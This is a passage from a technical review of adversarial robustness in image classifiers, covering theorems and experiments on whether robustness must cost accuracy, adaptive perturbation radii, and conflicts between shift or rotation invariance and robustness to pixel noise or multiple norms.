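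Another approach is to reduce the budget. Wang and colleagues use 4/255 for their main tests of whether attacks transfer between models. They argue that an attack at the common budget of 16/255 may succeed because it has destroyed relevant parts of the image, rather than because the models share a weakness. They also run tests at 16/255 in which the attack must produce one particular wrong label, since general damage is unlikely to do that. This second safeguard works less well for robust models, because the attack may produce that label by making the image look like that class to people as well.

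Even with many participants, there may be no single distance at which an image changes its label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images along networks' decision boundaries to study how people's perceptions differ. If about half of the viewers see a horse and the rest see a dog, a majority vote hides the disagreement. Separate ratings for each class, like those Golan and colleagues collected for digits, would preserve it.

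The reverse problem has received less attention. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies perturbations so large that the image is far from any natural picture, but the model still confidently gives the original label. According to the paper, it is an open question whether training against small perturbations helps with these large ones. The metamer experiments do not settle this question because they matched a network's internal activations, not just its final answer.

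## What the theorems say about robustness and accuracy

Robust image classifiers are still less accurate on unmodified images than the best ordinary ones. Researchers disagree about whether such a gap is unavoidable, partly because they use "tradeoff" for three different claims:

- Robust training lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs.
- Robust training makes a model miss changes that alter the true label.
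- No classifier can be both accurate and robust, whatever the training method.

One of these claims can be true without the others. In the earlier two-number example, the shifted classifier had perfect accuracy and zero robust error at a budget of 0.4, yet it mislabelled an altered input. Most of the theorems are about the first and third.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

The best-known impossibility result comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers:

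$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

The first number, $x_1$, predicts the label well, and each of the others predicts it very weakly. With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The average of the other 10,000 numbers has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

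An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak number by 0.06 in the wrong direction. The average then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and the second classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. Theorem 2.1 extends this to every possible classifier. If the ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

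With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ achieves it.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs that can arise in two ways. Suppose $x_1$ is +1 but the weak numbers average about −0.03. This could be an unaltered negative example whose first number is wrong, or a positive example that an attacker has shifted. A classifier can't distinguish the two, so it must give both the same answer. Answering "positive" resists the attack but misclassifies the unaltered negative example. Since $x_1$ is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, this choice can raise robust accuracy by up to 19 times as much as it lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

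More data or a better network doesn't remove the conflict, but the conflict depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average still has a mean of $0.02y$ after the attack, and the classifier that uses it has 97.7% robust accuracy.

It is also unclear whether an attack with a budget of 0.06 preserves the true label. Among unaltered inputs, almost all with a weak average near −0.03 are negative, whatever their first number. If an oracle labelled inputs by this average, the attack would change the true label, and the accurate classifier would be right to change its answer. If the oracle used $x_1$ instead, 5% of the dataset's labels would be wrong. The theorem proves a conflict between accuracy on the dataset's labels and robust error as usually defined. It doesn't show that a classifier must be either too sensitive or too invariant, because the oracle makes no mistakes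 under either labelling rule.

### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

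This equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a tradeoff, since both parts could be zero. To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues spread the data evenly between 0 and 1 and made the true label alternate between negative and positive in strips of width ε. The table adds error-region risk, which compares the model's prediction with the true label of the altered input.

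| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Every point lies within the perturbation budget ε of a strip with the other label, so a perfectly accurate classifier has the worst possible robust error, and a classifier that ignores its input does better. In this example, low robust error requires giving up both accuracy and sensitivity to meaningful change.

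The decomposition led to a widely used training method, TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is a score whose sign gives the answer, and φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative. The first term rewards correct answers on the original data. The second penalises the model if its answer at $x'$ differs from its answer at $x$, and λ controls the strength of this penalty. In the strip example, the solution is the perfect classifier when λ is very large and the constant classifier when λ is very small. The second term doesn't use the true label at $x'$, so it penalises justified changes of answer as well as mistaken ones.

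Liu finds that when the perturbation is fixed in advance, improving a model's accuracy on the original inputs or its stability can make it less accurate on perturbed inputs. With two classes, a model's answer on a perturbed input is right if it was right before and didn't change, or if it was wrong and did change. Suppose the two properties are independent, accuracy on the original inputs is 90%, and the perturbation leaves only 40% of answers unchanged. The model is then right on $0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6=42\%$ of perturbed inputs. Raising its accuracy on the original inputs to 100% lowers this to 40%. This cannot happen with robust error, because an input that the model misclassifies before the perturbation always counts as an error.

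### An exact result for Gaussian classes

The strip example is artificial, but a conflict also appears in one of the simplest problems in statistics. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes with normally distributed inputs, centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ with variance 1 in every direction. A share π of the data is positive. They proved that for an $\ell_2$ budget ε smaller than $\|\mu\|$, the classifier with the lowest robust error answers "positive" when

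$$x^\top\mu\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right)>\frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Setting ε to zero gives the most accurate classifier. The formula is easy to explain for a straight decision boundary, because the worst attack moves every example a distance ε towards the boundary, which has the same effect as moving each of the two centres ε towards the other. Proving that no curved boundary does better is harder. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when its edge expands by ε.

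If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero and the formula gives the same classifier for every budget, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Its robust error can still be high. With $\|\mu\|=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, its ordinary error is 15.9% and its robust error is 30.9%, and no other classifier has a lower error of either kind.

If one class is rarer, accuracy and robustness conflict. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with $\|\mu\|=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 20% positive examples. Along the line between the two class centres, the threshold for a "positive" label is 0.69 for the most accurate classifier and 1.39 for the most robust one. The paper's formulas give the following errors.

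| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error | Positive examples recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% |
| Most robust | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% |
| Always "negative" | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Reducing robust error by about two points lowers accuracy by two and a half points, and all of the lost accuracy is on the rare class. The constant classifier also has a lower robust error than the most accurate one. As ε approaches $\|\mu\|$, the threshold moves further out until the most robust classifier almost never predicts "positive".

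The effect can be more abrupt with three classes, where a small change in the distances or the budget can make the best robust classifier drop a class entirely. Dobriban and colleagues give an example in which the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the classes on either side make up 35% each. In this example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error than the most accurate classifier.

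These results hold for any network and any amount of data, but they rely on Gaussian classes, which overlap. An input in the overlap can belong to either class, so no classifier is perfect even without an attack.

### Classes that are far apart

Photographs of frogs and ships don't overlap in this way. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They proved that for any such dataset there is a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness at radius $r$.

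The proof constructs a classifier that scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, then picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered frog image is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least $2r$ from every other class. Changing the image by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so the frog class is still the nearest.

Yang and colleagues then measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. In two of them, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes), they found a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. The SVHN minimum below excludes three such images out of 73,257.

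| Dataset | Budget they compare with | Smallest distance, training to training | Half of it | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

In every dataset, half the smallest distance between differently labeled examples is larger than the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is about 27/255, more than three times the customary 8/255. The MNIST budget is small, but half the distance is also larger than the more common budget of 0.3. It is smaller than 0.4, so no classifier can have zero robust error on the whole MNIST training set at a budget of 0.4.

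Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the data in Tsipras and colleagues' construction are not separated, because normal distributions have unlimited tails and the first feature sometimes disagrees with the label. The two theorems are consistent because they apply to different kinds of data. The theorem about separated data describes these benchmarks better.

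The theorem falls short of providing a usable classifier in two ways. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, while the theorem's condition must hold for the whole distribution. The classifier in the proof also requires access to every possible member of each class. If it used only the training images, it would be an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and the training image nearest to a new frog image might well be a ship, even if the two were more than 0.22 apart.

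Their experiments suggest that the second gap matters a lot. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the best robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering ordinary accuracy. The network with dropout still had lower ordinary accuracy than a normally trained one, at 84.7% compared with 93.8%.

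### What lies between the classes

Even a complete set of separated data would not show that the perturbation budget is safe, because the oracle's boundary may lie anywhere in the gap between the classes. Turning an image into the nearest image from another class changes its label, so the distance between the two is only an upper bound on the label-changing distance $\varepsilon^*$, and showing that a budget is safe requires a lower bound.

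On MNIST, the theorem allows a classifier that labels every training digit correctly and gives the same label to every image within 0.3 of that digit. Such a classifier would be over-invariant, since people gave a different label to 26% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand within that limit.

On CIFAR-10, half the distance is 0.106. At a slightly smaller budget, people recognised only about a third of the images from one of Sharif and colleagues' attacks.

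Yang and colleagues therefore have a strong argument against the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets. Their result doesn't show whether robustness can reduce sensitivity to meaningful change.

### A cost that shrinks with more data

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, we still need to explain why training doesn't find it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) attributes part of the lost accuracy to having too little data. It shows that robust training can increase ordinary error even when every perturbation preserves the right answer.

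Their explanation uses linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data, and the training method picks the smallest weights. Suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+x_3$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If the only training example is (0, 0, 1), where $y=1$, the smallest weights that fit it are also (0, 0, 1).

Now add the altered copy (1, 1, 0), whose right answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on $x_1$ has improved from 0 to 0.5, but $x_2$ now has a weight of 0.5 when it should have none. Suppose that in new data $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero, with mean squares of 1 and 10. The average squared error was $1^2\times1=1$ before the copy was added, and afterwards it is

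$$0.5^2\times1+0.5^2\times10=2.75.$$

The extra example was correctly labelled, yet it nearly tripled the error. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general condition. Let $v$ be the part of the weight error that the extra data remove, $w$ the part that remains, and Σ the matrix of mean squares and products of the inputs. The reduction in ordinary error is

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative enough to outweigh it. In the example, $v=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $w=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$, so the two terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75. With enough varied data to determine all the weights, $w$ is zero and the error does not rise.

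Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a remedy called robust self-training. It uses an ordinary model to label extra unlabelled inputs and keeps the robust model's predictions close to those labels. In the example, the weights that fit both points while staying as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions are (10/11, 1/11, 1). Their average squared error is 0.09, lower than that of either earlier model. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method never increases ordinary error for linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone.

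They also found that the gap in ordinary error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. Neither set of experiments shows what would happen with unlimited data. Both observations could be right, since a gap could widen at first and narrow later.

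Robust training may need far more data than ordinary training. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) compares the two on separated data for which some linear classifier has zero robust error. For one family of such distributions, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows in proportion to the input dimension, while the number needed for ordinary classification doesn't depend on the dimension.

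More data does not help if the perturbations change the label, because training on those images with their original labels would teach a model the wrong answer more reliably. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people are both robust and accurate classifiers, because the perturbations are meant to be imperceptible. This is only approximately true on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues later judged 7.3% of attacked test images invalid.

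### Letting the right answer change

Another response is to change the definition of robustness, as Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) do in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ at $x$, and let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the model's estimate. They start from the fact that a model with $p_\theta = p_d$ is as accurate as possible but generally doesn't have the lowest robust error, which they regard as a paradox.

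The usual objective compares the model's estimate at the altered input $x'$ with the true probabilities at the original input $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of allowed inputs around $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This objective rewards local invariance, meaning the same output throughout $B(x)$. Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, uses the true probabilities at $x'$ instead:

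$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the true probability of a 5 is 10% at $x$ and 60% at $x'$. The usual objective rewards the model for outputting 10% at both points, whereas SCORE rewards it for outputting 60% at $x'$. Pang and colleagues call this local equivariance, because the model's output should change with the true probability. A model that outputs the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, so the most accurate model is also the most robust. SCORE is similar to error-region risk but uses probabilities instead of single labels.

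The difficulty is that nobody knows $p_d(y|x')$. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a proper distance between distributions, for which they prove that

$$|R-C|\;\le\;\text{SCORE}\;\le\;R+C,$$

where $R$ is the usual robust error, measured with the same distance, and $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within $B(x)$. Reducing $R$ lowers the upper limit on SCORE, so ordinary robust training helps at first. But once $R$ falls below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower limit. In one of their small examples $C$ was about 0.12, so a model with an $R$ of 0.02 would have a SCORE of at least 0.10. SCORE did begin to rise during training at about the point where $R$ passed $C$. This is a precise version of the idea that a model can be too robust.

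In practice they trained with squared error instead of KL, which gave some of the best robust accuracies on the leaderboard at the time. That method still attaches the original label to the altered image, so it gives the model no information about how the right answer changes. The definition also relies on $p_d(y|x')$, which is undefined for inputs that never occur in the data distribution unless an oracle supplies it. For example, a 3 that someone has edited into a 5 may never occur in the distribution behind MNIST.

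### Letting the radius vary

A single radius can be too large for some inputs and too small for others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the radius with a region that depends on the data. For an input $x$ whose most likely label is positive, the region contains every point that is closer to $x$ than to any place in the data where the most likely label is negative or the two labels are equally likely. Their ideal classifier gives the most likely label wherever there are data, and elsewhere copies the label of the nearest place with data.

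This classifier is as accurate as any classifier can be, and it gives the same prediction throughout each region. No equally accurate classifier can be constant over larger regions around all inputs at once. A nearest-neighbour classifier approaches this ideal as the dataset grows, if the number of voting neighbours increases faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but its share of the data shrinks to zero.

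In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) also argue for a radius that adapts to the data. Their workshop paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), shows when a fixed radius is acceptable. If 2% of the data lie within $r$ of the most accurate classifier's boundary, the most robust classifier at radius $r$ has an ordinary error at most two percentage points above the minimum. But they also construct data for which a slightly larger radius makes the two classifiers disagree on half of the inputs.

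Their adaptive loss counts an error if the classifier is wrong at $x$, or if it changes its answer somewhere in the largest ball around $x$ on which the ideal classifier is constant. Since the ideal classifier is unknown, they estimate the radius from the training data as

$$r(x_i)=c\times\big(\text{distance from }x_i\text{ to the nearest example with another label}\big).$$

When $c$ is at most ½, balls with different labels never overlap. In one example, the two classes are 0.2 apart on the left and 1.1 apart on the right. A fixed radius of 0.1 avoids overlap but allows a boundary very close to the data on the right. With $c=½$, the radii are 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right, so the boundary has to run near the middle of both gaps. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points sampled from these balls still approaches perfect accuracy if every input has a single correct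 label.

Both definitions remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy on the data, but neither prevents over-invariance, because they set the size of each region by the distance to other examples and not by the oracle. In the earlier example with two numbers, both favour a boundary halfway between the two groups of data, so they lead to the shifted classifier.

The same would happen on MNIST, where half the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest training digit of another class is always at least about 0.37. An adaptive radius with $c=½$ would therefore exceed the customary 0.3, which is already too large for some digits. An adaptive radius is safe only where the data come close to the true boundary.

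### Theory from 2026

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares two ways of turning a network's final features $z$ into a prediction. A standard output layer takes the dot product of $z$ with each class's weight vector and picks the class with the largest result. A distance-based layer picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest to $z$. In Wang's tests on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations could ruin the standard layer's accuracy while the distance-based layer stayed accurate.

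Wang explains this by how much a change in the features alters a score as a percentage of that score. Suppose the features and the class averages have length 10, and an attacker shifts the features by a length of 1. In a ResNet-50, the angle between an image's features and the weights for its class averages 66.8°, so a shift along the weights changes the standard score by $0.1/\cos 66.8°$, or about 25%. With the distance-based layer, the average angle is 74.3°, so the features are about 12.1 from the class average, and a shift of the same length changes that distance by at most 8%. The lower sensitivity also makes small but real differences between classes harder to detect, and distance-based layers tend to be less accurate on larger tasks.

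Wang's result is a tradeoff between two designs and doesn't limit what other classifiers can do. The measure is also an imperfect guide to robustness. A classifier's answers depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same constant to every score would change the relative sensitivity without changing any answer. The result fits the general pattern in which reducing all sensitivity also removes some useful sensitivity, but it doesn't show that this loss is unavoidable.

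*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) considers robustness to a change of environment, such as a new hospital or camera, rather than to perturbations within a norm ball. A model can raise its training accuracy by using any correlation in the data, including those that break in a new environment. The paper proposes relying on features that cause the label, since these stay predictive when other things change. This requires knowing or finding out which features are causal, and it does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

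## Invariance to shifts and rotations against robustness to pixel noise

Adversarial training makes a model ignore small changes to pixel values. A classifier should also ignore some much larger changes, since a photograph of a frog still shows a frog after someone moves or tilts the camera. If learning to ignore shifts and rotations makes a model more sensitive to pixel noise, the conflict is between two kinds of sensitivity, so it could exist even when every change keeps the true label.

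### Two ways to make a model ignore shifts

A model is invariant to a transformation $T$, such as a shift by one pixel, if $f(Tx)=f(x)$ for every input. This differs from giving the same answer throughout a norm ball. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some white pixels black, so the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change is close to 1, more than three times the customary budget. But a 28-by-28 image has only 784 shifted versions if the shifts are circular, meaning that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. A norm ball contains only images close to the original, but it includes every combination of small pixel changes.

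One way to get this invariance is augmentation, the same training on altered copies that can break superficial correlations. Another is to build it into the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so when the input shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. This property is equivariance, and *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) defines invariance as the special case in which the output doesn't change at all. Averaging each filter's output over all positions, known as global average pooling, discards the position and makes the result invariant. Group-equivariant networks extend the idea to rotations, for example by applying each filter at four orientations 90° apart. (Pang and colleagues' local equivariance is a different idea, in which the output follows the true label probabilities.)

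Standard convolutional networks are only roughly invariant to shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a one-pixel shift can change their output a great deal. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) found that data augmentation affected invariance more than the number of pooling layers or the filter size did.

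Even perfect invariance does not directly protect a model against noise. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we have it all?* that shifting or rotating a perturbation leaves its $\ell_\infty$ size unchanged. If some noise fools an invariant model on an image, the shifted noise fools it on the shifted image. The model is therefore as robust on the shifted images as on the originals, whether that robustness is high or low.

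### Two dots on a small image

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which shift invariance reduces robustness. One class is a single image of a white dot (pixel value 1) on a grey background (0), and the other is the same image with a black dot (−1). Suppose each image has 16 pixels in a 4 by 4 grid.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and classifies the image by the sign of the sum. To separate these two images, it can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. The images are 2 apart in $\ell_2$ distance and the boundary lies halfway between them, so an attacker has to erase the dot completely to reach it.

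Now suppose the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears. A white dot at pixel $i$ has the score $w_i$, so all 16 weights must be positive. If the squares of the weights sum to 1, an image's distance from the boundary equals the size of its score, and the smallest weight determines how close the nearest image is. The best choice is to make all the weights equal:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{16}}=0.25.$$

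The distance to the boundary has fallen from 1 to 0.25, and the margin between the classes from 2 to 0.5. An attacker can now change the classifier's output to "black" by subtracting slightly more than 1/16 from every pixel, even though the picture still shows a bright dot on grey. With $d$ pixels the margin is $2/\sqrt d$, or about 0.07 for a 28-by-28 image. Singla and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier invariant to circular shifts can separate classes only by total brightness.

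Most of this loss comes from the linear rule, not the invariance. A white dot and a black dot in different places are about 1.41 apart, so a shift-invariant classifier could keep every image 0.71 from the boundary. One such classifier adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and outputs "white" if the sum is positive. The smallest successful attack dims the white dot to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5, a total change of 0.71 for any image size.

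Neural networks can represent such a rule, but they may not learn it. Singla and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling learns the brightness rule from the two dot images. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, learns the wide-margin rule. Networks of ordinary size behaved similarly.

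### From dots to photographs

Singla and colleagues then varied shift invariance in a network trained on MNIST. The filters were as large as the image, and they changed only how far the image wrapped around at its edges. The network gave shifted copies of a digit the same label 18% of the time with no wrapping and 98% of the time with the most wrapping. The more invariant versions were less robust to both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

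The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On ImageNet, AlexNet gave two shifted versions of an image the same label 78% of the time, while the other convolutional networks did so more than 85% of the time, and AlexNet was more robust than they were. Two vision transformers were also less shift-invariant and more robust than two ResNets. But these networks differ in many other ways, so shift invariance may not be the cause of the differences in robustness.

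In one experiment, the shift-invariant network was more robust. Singla and colleagues compared two artificial datasets with 2,000 numbers per input. The first contained random orthogonal vectors. The second contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example, with 50 examples per class.

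| Data | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Singla and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension. The shifted copies of a random pattern span the whole space, whereas those of a wave are all mixtures of the same sine and cosine and so span only two dimensions. The dot example suggests a further reason. The values in every wave sum to zero, so total brightness cannot separate the two classes, and the network must have learned a nonlinear rule. Shift invariance may therefore do the most harm when it leads a network to rely on brightness.

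### Rotation range against pixel budget

Kamath and colleagues studied random rotations and shifts in theory and in experiments. Their theory adapts the task from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one number matches the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $d$ others are weakly correlated with it. In the adapted task, each weak number has a mean of $2y/\sqrt d$ or $-2y/\sqrt d$, according to a fixed pattern of signs, and a rotation shifts the weak numbers cyclically. For a suitable $p$ and pattern, the classifier that is most accurate on unrotated data has an accuracy of at least 97% on that data, but at most 85% after a rotation.

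Let $S$ be a classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated data and $R$ its accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $4/\sqrt d$. Their Theorem 2 amounts to

$$R\le 1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,S.$$

With $p=0.6$, a classifier that uses only the first number scores 60% on both measures. A classifier that reaches 90% on rotated data can score at most 40% under attack.

This task is a poor model of rotated photographs. Rotating a real photograph by 30° changes it far more than any customary attack budget allows, whereas a rotation in this task changes each weak number's mean by at most $4/\sqrt d$, which is exactly the attacker's budget. The attacker can therefore imitate any rotation, a fact that the supplement to *Can we have it all?* uses in another proof, so a classifier's accuracy on rotated data is never lower than its accuracy under attack. The theorem extends the known conflict between accuracy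 and robustness to rotated data, but it doesn't show that resisting noise makes a model worse at handling rotations.

As Kamath and colleagues widened the range of rotations in ordinary training from none to 180° in either direction, both standard and group-equivariant networks became more invariant to rotation and less robust to pixel noise. But none of these networks had adversarial training, and the standard one had almost no robustness to perturbations of 8/255 even without rotations, so the rotations weakened models that were already fragile.

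Kamath and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget in adversarial training, which made predictions less stable under rotations and shifts. The table gives results for VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. CuSP is the curriculum they propose.

| Training | Unmodified images | Random rotations up to 180° | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
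| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then CuSP | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy on rotated images by only about one point, compared with 13 points on unmodified ones. The conflict is much clearer when training includes both rotations and adversarial noise. Adding rotations to adversarial training raised accuracy on rotated images by 21 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12. It also lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 25 points, so the network may simply have struggled with a much harder task.

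The CuSP results support that explanation. When the network was trained for one property after the other, it lost the first while learning the second. CuSP instead runs PGD on randomly rotated images and increases both the rotation range and the perturbation budget each time the learning rate drops. In the version in the table, the range grew from 120° to 150° and then 180°, while the budget grew from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. This beat plain adversarial training with rotations on all three measures, so poor training accounted for part of the apparent tradeoff. Still, no version came near both 84% on rotated images and 45% under attack.

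Rotation can change an image's correct label. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a digit classifier that ignores every rotation is over-invariant.

### Robustness to one norm against robustness to another

Robustness to one kind of pixel noise can also conflict with robustness to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier has a lower average error against them than a constant classifier. They prove that small $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations are mutually exclusive in the original task from Tsipras and colleagues.

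In the earlier version with 10,000 weak numbers, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label, two simple classifiers have opposite weaknesses.

- Changing the first number from 1 to −1 takes an $\ell_1$ budget of only 2 but an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2 as well. A classifier that uses only this number resists small $\ell_\infty$ attacks and fails against the $\ell_1$ attack.
- Moving every weak number by 0.06 takes an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 but an $\ell_1$ budget of 600. A classifier that uses only their average resists the $\ell_1$ attack and fails against the $\ell_\infty$ one.

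By the theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks when their budgets are 0.06 and 2. However, at least one of these attacks may change the true label, depending on which numbers determine it. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations and shifts. In this task, the rotations and shifts can hide the first number among the weak ones.

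The conflict was much milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against a single attack reached 71.0% accuracy against that attack for $\ell_\infty$ and 66.2% for $\ell_1$. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image classified 61.1% correctly when the attacker could choose either, about five points below the best possible result of 66.2%. It also reached 100% accuracy on the perturbed *training* images, so the two demands were compatible on those images and the difficulty was in generalising to new ones.

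On MNIST, training against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together gave only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of a flaw in the training. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops $\ell_\infty$ noise but also leaves gradient-based $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks without a useful gradient. Those attacks then failed during training even though the network was still vulnerable to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations.

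A classifier that resists each change separately may also be vulnerable to both together. When an attacker could combine a smaller rotation and shift with weaker $\ell_\infty$ noise, accuracy on MNIST fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

*Generalist++* (2025) lists the loss of robustness when training and test norms differ as one of the main difficulties of adversarial training. *S2O* (2026) takes an existing method for training against several norms and adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can choose among all three norms, at two sets of budgets.

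### Symmetric networks that resist noise

Other studies have found that symmetry improves robustness. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tested a ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer was equivariant to 90° rotations, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, it scored 52.4% under PGD, compared with 54.0% for a standard network with adversarial training.

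This score is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training and warrants caution. Wang and colleagues tested the network only with PGD and the fast gradient sign method, not with the stronger AutoAttack. Their theory also doesn't explain the score, because it shows only that the gradient has the same length at every rotated copy of an image, and that length could be large.

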